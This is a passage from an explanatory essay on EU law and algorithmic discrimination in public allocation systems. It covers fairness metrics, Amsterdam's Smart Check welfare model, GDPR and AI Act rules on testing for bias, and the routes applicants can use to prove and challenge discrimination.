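Some correction is possible despite these theorems, although they are sometimes taken to mean that nothing can be done. If the city gave homes only to high-need applicants and housed 80 per cent of those in each group, precision and both error rates would be equal across groups, but overall selection rates would not. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) adds that decisions based on a calibrated score can sometimes have equal error rates, if the two requirements are imposed separately. Its method removed the imbalance in COMPAS's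 risk classifications while keeping the scores calibrated.

### Which measure fits which legal question

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Legal question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 22.9% | 13.3% | Does the system put a group at a particular disadvantage? |
| Selection rate among lower-need applicants | 12% | 6% | Does the legitimate aim explain the disadvantage? |
| False negative rate | 50% | 50% | Does the system serve its aim equally well for both groups? |
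| False positive rate | 12% | 6% | Who gains or suffers from its mistakes, and is that proportionate? |
| Precision and calibration | 62.5% precision | 62.5% precision | Is the score an appropriate means, and accurate enough for Article 5 of the GDPR? |

So a city cannot answer a complaint about the 6 per cent by pointing out that precision is equal for A and B. Precision helps the city defend the score as a tool, but an applicant from B with lower need still has half the chance of a similar applicant from A, which the city has to justify.

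None of these measures settles whether there is direct discrimination. A simple check is to change only the ethnic group in an applicant's file and run the model again. If the result changes, the model treats people differently because of ethnic origin, even if all the group averages are equal. An unchanged result does not rule out direct discrimination, because the designers may have chosen a criterion in order to exclude a particular group.

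A city also has to look at combinations of groups. *It's complicated* (2025) describes intersectional discrimination, which is based on more than one characteristic at once, as a challenge to traditional equality law. Women in B might do worse than both women in A and men in B. But figures for smaller groups are less reliable. In a subgroup of 30 applicants, one home more or less changes the selection rate by over three percentage points.

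Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, trained models on three standard datasets with a demographic parity requirement built in, and checked the results for conditional disparity. The correction performed differently on each dataset, so a method's success in one system is no evidence that it will work in another. In Amsterdam, a correction that worked in a test did not work in live use of the same system.

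### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of their investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

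The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 variables, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and left out sex, age, nationality and postcode. The city chose a type of model whose scores are fairly easy to explain. Any application scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The training data were weaker than the model's design. Investigators had marked over half of the training cases as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of applicants. The city also admitted that the marking was partly subjective, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists. The group obtained the model, and the city ran tests for them on data it could not legally share.

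For its first bias test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts review the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The original model's figures differ by nationality.

| Original Smart Check model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
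| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the last measure and harder on non-Dutch applicants by the others. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones counted as worth investigating. This difference causes the measures to give different results, as differences in need do in the housing example. If the reviewers were more suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, the difference may be partly an error.

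Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That aim was sensible, but the measure understates the problem. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants whose files did not merit an investigation, who have the strongest complaint, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged.

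The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city tested its caseworkers too, which authorities rarely do, and found that they erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators marked 40 of the first group and 60 of the second as suspicious. If suspicion had nothing to do with nationality, each group would have 50 suspicious cases. The standard technique weights each suspicious Western case by 50/40 = 1.25 and each suspicious non-Western case by 50/60 ≈ 0.83, and swaps the two weights for the unsuspicious cases.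 The model is then less likely to treat traits common among non-Western applicants as warning signs.

After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants in the test data were wrongly flagged at almost the same rate, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and full-time parents, already at a disadvantage, fell further behind other applicants. The theorems rule out perfect equality on every measure at once, but not progress on several, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in considering such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

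The live pilot ran in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than foreigners, so both biases had reversed. The model increased the number of investigations instead of reducing it, and the share that found errors was about the same as with caseworkers.

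The extra investigations occurred because the cut-off was too low, as the city had trained the model on a pool in which suspicious cases were far more common than among ordinary applicants. Nobody has explained the reversal. It may be partly due to chance, since a few wrong flags can noticeably shift the rates in a pilot of this size, and the correction may have fitted the test data too closely. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results for the journalists.

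In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to defend an algorithm with an enormous bias. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted another 12 months of testing, but conceded that the city could not be certain the model didn't discriminate. In March 2022 a council of benefit recipients and their advocates had called for the project to end, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city later estimated that the project, including the pilot, had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

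On the evidence, Amsterdam was right to stop using the model, which no longer had any benefit that could justify its effects. But the city went back to caseworkers, who are equally bound by equality law and whom its own tests had found to be biased. It has also repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

### Which sensitive data a public body may use for testing

Amsterdam could test for unequal outcomes by nationality, age and sex because none of these is special category data under Article 9 of the GDPR. It still needed an ordinary legal basis and a good reason for using each item. However, nationality does not distinguish Dutch citizens with Surinamese grandparents from other Dutch citizens. To find out whether a model disadvantages them, a city needs data on ethnic origin, which Article 9 generally forbids it to process. The same restriction applies to data on religion, health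 and sexual orientation.

Article 22(4)'s restrictions on automated decisions do not apply to a test for unequal outcomes, because the test decides nobody's case. The city needs only one of the exceptions in Article 9. Explicit consent is more plausible for a test than for a decision, since an applicant who declines to state her ethnic origin loses nothing, but those who consent may not be typical of all applicants. National law may also allow a statistics office to link the records and return only totals, as happened with the Dutch student grants. Article 9 still applies if the city guesses ethnic origin from surnames, because the Court of Justice treats data as sensitive if a sensitive characteristic can be deduced from them.

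Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, added a permission for providers of high-risk systems to process special category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many used for public benefits. A provider is the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A city that built its own model could therefore use the permission, but one that bought a model was normally only a "deployer" and could not.

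The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, deleted Article 10(5) and moved its permission to a new Article 4a. Paragraph 1 keeps the permission for providers of high-risk systems. Where bias is likely to harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, Paragraph 2 extends it to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems. The preamble calls the detection and correction of bias a substantial public interest, which links the permission to the exception in Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR.

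To use sensitive data to correct bias, the body must still show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must pseudonymise the sensitive data, limit their reuse and control who sees them, and it may not give other parties access. It must record why it needed the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. In January 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended keeping the "strictly necessary" standard, according to the National Law Review, and the final text keeps it.

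The ban on access by others makes it harder to bring in an outside auditor. One possible solution, based on the arrangement between Amsterdam and the journalists, is for the auditor to write the tests and the city to run them. The city would share only the totals, so the auditor would have to trust its figures.

Article 4a permits a city to use sensitive data, but few European authorities record ethnic origin, so the city may have no such data to use. The article also covers only AI systems, a term that generally excludes programs that only apply rules written by people. A simple points system like the Dutch student grant profile may therefore fall outside it, although that profile did as much harm as many models learned from data.

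Article 4a permits a city that buys a system to test it for bias, but paragraph 2 also states that it creates no obligation to do so. Where Article 22 applies and a law authorises the decision, a duty to test follows from *SCHUFA*, because a controller can hardly prevent discriminatory effects that it has never looked for.

### When a correction favours a group

A city that finds an unjustified gap has to correct it without creating a new one. The simplest way is to change a rule for everybody. Suppose the score in the housing example gives points for years of residence in the city, and this explains why B gets only 15 of the 75 lower-band homes. If the city can't justify the points and removes them, about ten more homes may go to B. Some applicants from A lose out, but the city treats no one differently because of ethnic origin.

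The city could instead reserve 25 of those homes for B, or add points to the score of every applicant from B. The totals might be the same, but the city would now refuse some applicants from A because of their ethnic origin. This is direct discrimination unless it qualifies as positive action. Article 5 of the Race Equality Directive allows, but does not require, member states to adopt measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. National laws differ on who may take such measures, so a city needs to check its country's rules first.

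The Court of Justice has set strict limits on preferences, mostly in cases about women and jobs. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred the woman when a man and a woman were equally qualified. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because the employer had to consider each man's individual circumstances and could choose him on that basis. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a preference for women who were sufficiently qualified but less qualified than a male candidate. It was more lenient in *Badeck* (2000), where it accepted minimum shares of women that were based on their share of graduates and did not give them automatic preference.

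It is uncertain how these rulings apply to ethnic origin and housing, but a home is a final benefit, like the job in *Kalanke*. A fixed quota or an automatic bonus for B would therefore be risky. Helping B's applicants fill in the form or obtain a medical certificate would be much safer.

*The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) argues that not every correction that takes account of groups is positive action. Treating them all that way assumes that the uncorrected algorithm is neutral, so that any change favours a group. If the data understate a group's need or the model predicts less accurately for that group, the correction only removes an error. The paper cites the dating app Breeze, which asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute replied that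 this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to take measures.

Weerts and colleagues' argument is convincing for errors of measurement, but the housing example suggests that it is weaker when recorded need is accurate. Moving the first ten homes gives lower-need applicants the same chance in both groups. Moving another ten would equalise overall selection rates, with 140 homes for A and 60 for B. But if the high-need rates stayed at 50 per cent, the city would then house 8 per cent of A's lower-need applicants and 14 per cent of B's. Unless B's need is understated, moving the second ten homes gives B a preference, which requires the same justification as positive action. Weerts and colleagues would reply that a difference in recorded need can also reflect past injustice. That is often true, but the Court has so far treated measures to correct such injustice as an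 exception to equal treatment that must be interpreted narrowly.

Scores make the case law harder to apply. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a woman with a score of 0.90 and a man with 0.92. If the model is too imprecise to distinguish them, they are arguably equally qualified, and a flexible preference for the woman might be lawful. If a judge treats the 0.02 difference as meaningful, the woman is less qualified and preferring her would conflict with *Abrahamsson*.

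Amsterdam's reweighting lies between a neutral rule and a quota. The city used nationality to train the model, but the finished model did not use an applicant's nationality and scored everyone by the same formula. The Court of Justice has not ruled on this technique. The better view is that it prevents discrimination as long as it removes an error that the city has found. Once the pilot showed Dutch nationals at a disadvantage, the city could no longer have defended the same weights as correcting an error.

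Separate cut-offs for each group are harder to defend, though they may be statistically sound if, for example, a score of 50 reflects greater need in B than in A. Two applicants with the same score would get different decisions because of their ethnic origin, and the city would have to know that origin whenever it decides a case. Article 4a of the AI Act does not permit this use of the data, since it covers the detection and correction of bias and requires the city to delete the data afterwards. In a solely automated system, the city would also need a law that satisfies Article 22(4). The city would usually do better to find out why the score understates need in B and correct the score.

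## How an applicant can prove discrimination and who enforces the rules

An applicant who is refused housing usually has only a letter, while the city can test its score for unequal results using its own records. Suppose she belongs to group B in the housing example, has lower recorded need, and suspects that the score disadvantages people like her. She has to find out how the city reached its decision, and then show enough of a disadvantage that a court will ask the city to justify it.

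### Asking the city for an explanation

An applicant can start by sending the city an access request under Article 15 of the GDPR. The request is free, and the city must answer within a month, or within three if the request is complicated. If software alone made the decision, Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If an official made it, she may have no right under the GDPR to learn the logic, but she can still ask for the data the city holds about her. This includes her score, which is personal data even though the city calculated it.

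Lawyers long disagreed about whether "meaningful information" includes an explanation of the individual decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no right to such an explanation, since the word "explanation" appears only in recital 71. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation.

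An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained itself sufficiently. CK tried to enforce that ruling, but the responsible authority, the City of Vienna, considered that the company had done enough. She sued again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

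The Court held that the controller must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must let the person see which of her data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, and the system's complexity does not excuse the controller from this duty. For profiling, the Court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result.

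In the housing example, the city might give a short, useful explanation: "You had 52 points and needed 60. You receive two points for each year of residence, so with seven years instead of three you would have received an offer." An optimiser's decision is harder to explain. Anna missed out on the flat only because of Ben's figures, so a truthful explanation would reveal something about Ben.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

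If a controller believes that a full explanation would expose a trade secret or somebody else's data, *Dun & Bradstreet* requires it to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court of Justice also rejected an Austrian provision that generally excluded access where it would compromise a business secret, because national law may not decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

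A city that buys its score from a supplier therefore cannot rely on the supplier's confidentiality clause to refuse an applicant's access request. Fraud detection allows more secrecy, because Article 23 of the GDPR lets a law restrict the right of access to protect public interests such as taxation and social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. A law that always kept all fraud models secret would probably meet the same objection as the Austrian provision, but the Court was dealing with the rights of companies and third parties and did not decide this.

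Enforcing the right can also be slow. The Court answered more than five years after the Austrian ruling in CK's favour, and the dispute then had to return to the court in Vienna.

### Whether one explanation can reveal a disadvantage to a group

An individual explanation can expose direct discrimination quite easily. If the Austrian employment service had told a woman that a man with otherwise identical data would have scored higher, she would have needed no further evidence that it scored women differently.

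For indirect discrimination, she learns the criterion from the explanation but not its effect on the group. She can sometimes show that effect from published statistics. Suppose the city's figures show that 70 per cent of the majority but only 35 per cent of group B have lived there for at least seven years. The Race Equality Directive covers a rule that "would put" a group at a disadvantage, so she can argue from these figures without knowing who received the homes.

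This works for a simple points system, but much less well for a model with two hundred variables. As the Dutch student grant profile showed, several criteria can combine into a disparity that none of them would reveal alone. The controller can also choose which explanation to give. Our applicant would have received an offer with four more years of residence, but perhaps also with one more child or a worse medical report. If the city mentions only the medical report, its letter is accurate, but she never learns about the residence points. The duty to explain the principles actually applied should rule this out, but she can't easily check whether the city has complied.

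In CK's case, the Vienna court's expert thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose much more: her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that earn the same value. He thought it should also list the scores it had produced with the same calculation during the six months before and after hers, so that CK could verify the company's account. If the list also recorded each person's sex or origin, it would show whether scores differed between groups.

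The Court did not give CK a right to that list. Since it concerns other people, the company would have to submit it to the authority or the court, which could then release all, part or none of it. A judge or regulator can therefore compare groups more realistically than an applicant can. Refused applicants can pool their letters, but the letters contain no information about the people who succeeded. Requesting anonymous totals under freedom of information law will often be more useful than collecting many individual explanations.

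### What raises a presumption of discrimination

Article 8 of the Race Equality Directive divides the burden of proof. The applicant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the authority must then prove that it did not discriminate. She doesn't have to prove that her ethnic origin caused the refusal, and national law may let her use statistics to establish indirect discrimination. Directives 2000/78 and 2004/113 contain the same rule for the grounds and fields they cover.

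The Court of Justice developed this approach in *Danfoss* (1989), a case about a Danish company that added individual supplements to its basic wages. Men earned about 7 per cent more than women on average, but employees could not tell how the company calculated the supplements. The Court held that where a pay system totally lacks transparency, a woman only has to show a difference in average pay across a relatively large number of employees. The employer must then prove that its practice is not discriminatory, which forces it to explain the system.

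An applicant scored by an opaque allocation algorithm cannot see why it placed her where it did, but she may be able to show that the city housed 22.9 per cent of group A and 13.3 per cent of group B. With 1,000 applicants, those figures should be enough to require the city to explain the difference.

Without any figures, an applicant's position is much weaker. In *Meister* (2012), a German company twice rejected an engineer of Russian origin without interviewing her, and would not tell her whether it had hired someone else. The Court held that the equality directives gave her no right to that information, but that a refusal to disclose anything can help raise a presumption of discrimination, together with other facts such as her undisputed qualifications. The Court had taken a similar view in *Kelly* (2011), where a man wanted to see the other applications for a university course in Dublin.

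A city's silence therefore counts against it, but is probably not enough by itself. The applicant also needs other evidence, such as local population statistics, a test by journalists, or an internal document in which the city mentions the risk of discrimination. In *CHEZ*, the Court considered it relevant that the electricity company had claimed that meter tampering in the Roma district was common knowledge instead of producing evidence of it.

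### What the authority must then prove

The city can challenge the facts behind the presumption, for example by showing that the gap disappears among applicants with the same need. In the housing example, this would only partly succeed, because lower-need applicants from A are still twice as likely to get a home.

The city would then have to produce evidence that objectively justifies the residence points. If the claim is one of direct discrimination, it must instead show that the reason for the treatment had nothing to do with ethnic origin. A city that does not understand its own model cannot do either. This is probably the strongest practical argument for documenting and testing an algorithm before using it, since the authority bears the burden of explaining the result.

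Under Article 8(5), member states need not apply the shift in proceedings where the court itself investigates the facts. This exception matters for public bodies because administrative courts in Germany and several other countries work this way. Such a court can order the city to produce its files, so the applicant may not be worse off, but she depends on the judge to ask for the right ones.

Where the equality directives do not apply, as with age in housing, an applicant can still rely on Article 5(2) of the GDPR, which requires the controller to demonstrate compliance. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a case about a data breach at the Bulgarian tax agency, the Court held that the agency had to prove its security measures were appropriate, even in a claim for damages. The same reasoning should apply to fairness and accuracy, although the Court has not yet applied it to a discriminatory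 score.

### Where she can take the case

| Route | Who may start it | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | The person affected, a non-profit organisation acting for her, or the authority itself | An order to give access, correct data, change the processing or stop it, and sometimes a fine |
| Equality body | Anyone who believes she is a victim, or the body itself | An opinion or, in some countries, a binding decision, with measures to end the discrimination |
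| Administrative court | The refused applicant, and organisations where national law allows it | Annulment of the refusal and usually a new decision |
| Damages claim under Article 82 of the GDPR | A person who has suffered damage | Compensation |
| Collective action under Article 80 of the GDPR | A non-profit organisation, with a mandate or, in some countries, without one | The result of the complaint or court claim that it brings |

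A complaint to the data protection authority costs nothing, and the authority can demand documents that the applicant would never see. It can also ban the system for everyone. But it cannot give her a flat or order compensation. If it rejects her complaint, she can take the authority to court, as OQ did in *SCHUFA*.

An administrative court can deal with the flat more directly, but the applicant usually has to act quickly. In Germany, she generally has one month to challenge an official decision, while the city may take up to three months to answer her access request. She should therefore challenge the refusal at once and add her reasons later. Even if she wins, the flat may have gone to someone else, in which case she can expect at most a new decision about the next one.

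Compensation under Article 82 requires a breach of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between the two. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a breach alone is not enough, but that non-material damage, such as distress, does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. Awards are meant to compensate the victim, not to punish the controller, so they may be small.

Causation is difficult to prove when a resource is scarce. In the housing example, the city refused 235 lower-need applicants from B, and removing the residence points would have given B about ten more homes. An applicant picked at random from those 235 therefore had only about a 4 per cent chance of being one of the ten. Causation is easier to prove with an algorithm than with a caseworker, because the city can rerun the algorithm without the unlawful criterion and see exactly who would have been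 housed. It can do this only if it has kept the data and the right version of the model, and Amsterdam could not exactly reproduce some of its own results.

Equality law also provides compensation, on terms that national law sets. A public body may prefer to pay without admitting discrimination. In *Braathens* (2021), an airline had agreed to pay a passenger of Chilean origin whom it had singled out for a security check, but denied discriminating against him. The Court of Justice held that he must still be able to obtain a ruling on whether discrimination had occurred. This matters for an algorithm because paying one applicant leaves the score in place for the others.

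### Stronger equality bodies on paper

Every member state has at least one equality body, a public institution that promotes equal treatment and helps victims of discrimination. EU law left these bodies' powers largely to national governments until two directives set minimum standards in 2024. *Council Directive (EU) 2024/1499* (Council of the European Union, 2024) covers most areas of public allocation, and Directive 2024/1500 covers sex equality at work.

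Equality bodies must now be able to take complaints free of charge, conduct inquiries, and state whether discrimination occurred. They must have effective rights of access to the information they need, which addresses the applicant's main difficulty. Under the preamble, they should use these powers to establish the facts that raise a presumption of discrimination, and they should have the staff and technology to assess automated systems, which few applicants' lawyers could do alone.

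The directives let governments limit this by giving the inquiries to another authority, suspending an inquiry while a court is hearing the same case, or choosing whether the body issues binding decisions or only opinions. An equality body must be able to submit observations to courts. It must also have at least one of these rights: to sue on behalf of victims, to support their lawsuits, or to sue in its own name.

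An equality body's right to sue in its own name is the power best suited to algorithms, because the body could challenge a housing score before anyone discovered that it had harmed them. In *Feryn* (2008), a Belgian equality body sued a company whose director had said publicly that he would not hire immigrants. The Court of Justice held that this could be direct discrimination even though no particular applicant had come forward. But the new directives do not extend the underlying ban on discrimination to further grounds or fields.

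Governments had until 19 June 2026 to write the standards into national law. In July the Commission sent formal letters to 22 of the 27 member states for failing to report that they had fully done so, according to the European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*. The exceptions were Bulgaria, Italy, Latvia, Slovenia and Sweden. The Commission can take states that do not comply to the Court of Justice and ask for financial penalties, according to ENIL's *The EU takes legal action against Member States*. Equality bodies can still act in countries that received a letter. France and the Netherlands both received one, yet the French ombudsman investigated the family benefits score and the Dutch institute ruled on the dating app Breeze.

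Lack of awareness is a more basic problem. In an EU survey that the Council of the European Union cites, 71 per cent of people from ethnic minorities or immigrant groups knew of no organisation that helps victims of discrimination.

### Collective action

Organisations can help enforce the rules when an applicant cannot do so alone. Under Article 80(1) of the GDPR, she can authorise a non-profit body active in data protection to complain or sue for her, and to claim compensation if national law permits. Article 80(2) lets member states allow such bodies to act without a mandate, though not to claim compensation. In *Meta Platforms Ireland* (2022), the Court of Justice held that a body acting without a mandate does not have to identify a particular person whose rights were breached.

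This makes Article 80(2) particularly useful against a system whose victims don't know it exists. But it depends on national law, as do the separate rules on when associations may go to an administrative court. The organisations that challenged the French family benefits score relied on such rules, so the same case might be inadmissible elsewhere.

### The fine on Uber

The largest recent example of a collective complaint involves a private company, Uber. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million over the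 information Uber gave drivers and €290 million over data transfers.

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and blocked others, temporarily or permanently, because of low customer ratings. The Dutch data protection authority found no human involvement in these decisions, which cost the drivers their income from the platform. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists breaches of Article 22 and of the duty to inform people in Article 13. Uber has ended the practices and appealed. It disputes some of the facts and told Reuters, in a report carried by Euronext, that it had never automated permanent deactivations.

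The temporary blocking is the part most relevant to public bodies. The authority treated a driver's loss of income while he was suspected of fraud as a significant effect, even if he later got his account back. A benefits office that lets software stop payments while it investigates affects claimants in much the same way, so the decision supports applying Article 22 there.

The decision is weaker guidance on the cases that public bodies usually present. Because no human was involved, the authority did not have to decide when an official's approval is merely a formality. The breaches also concern automation and information, not discrimination.

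A public body can infer very little about its own risk from the amount Uber has to pay. For a company, the maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A city has no comparable turnover, so its maximum would normally be €20 million, about a fortieth of Uber's amount. Article 83(7) also lets member states exempt public authorities from fines, as Germany and Austria largely do. The Netherlands does not, and fined its finance minister €2.75 million over the childcare benefits system.

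An order to stop is the more serious threat to a public body. Such an order cost the Austrian employment service nearly all of its investment in the jobseeker score, although the service later won in court.

### What the AI Act will add

The AI Act treats the same systems as products that need testing and supervision. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The preamble mentions social security, health care and housing assistance. Other entries cover emergency triage and assigning people to schools. A listed system can be exempt if it performs only a minor or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people, so a system that scores jobseekers on their predicted prospects would still be high-risk.

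It is less certain whether Article 22 covers fraud models. A model that selects claimants for a check does not itself reduce or reclaim a benefit, but the authority uses it to find benefits to reclaim, so the authority would be unwise to assume that Article 22 does not apply.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a public body to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses most high-risk systems. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the system, who is likely to be affected and what harms they could face, how humans will supervise the system, and what the body will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The body must report the results to the authority that supervises AI systems. It does not have to repeat what its GDPR impact assessment already covers.

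For our applicant, the assessment is mainly a source of evidence. If the city wrote that recent arrivals might lose out and did nothing about it, a court could take that into account. If the city never considered ethnic minorities at all, it will find it harder to claim that it chose the mildest suitable rule. But Article 27 requires the city to describe risks, not to publish selection rates by group, so the assessment could be complete while the 12 and 6 per cent rates remain undiscovered.

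Article 77 of the AI Act may help more, because it gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies designated by the member state, access to documents kept under the Act. If the documents do not settle whether discrimination occurred, the equality body can ask for a technical test of the system.

Article 86 of the Act also gives a person the right to ask a public body to explain the role that a high-risk system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It need not be solely automated, so the right applies even when a housing officer relies on a ranking but makes the decision herself. This fills much of the gap left by Article 15(1)(h). Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right,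 or to simple programs that fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

Most of this does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the EU postponed them because technical standards and certification bodies were not ready. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties for Annex III systems, including the fundamental rights assessment, begin on 2 December 2027.

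The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The postponement does not mention the chapter that contains it, so an applicant could argue that the right has existed since August 2026. The city would answer that the provision classifying systems as high-risk does not apply yet, so the right does not yet cover any system. The city's reading seems safer to plan for, and it leaves applicants with the GDPR and national law until December 2027. The wait may be even longer for systems that public authorities already use by then, because the original Act gave their providers and users until August 2030 to comply, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* records no change to that date.
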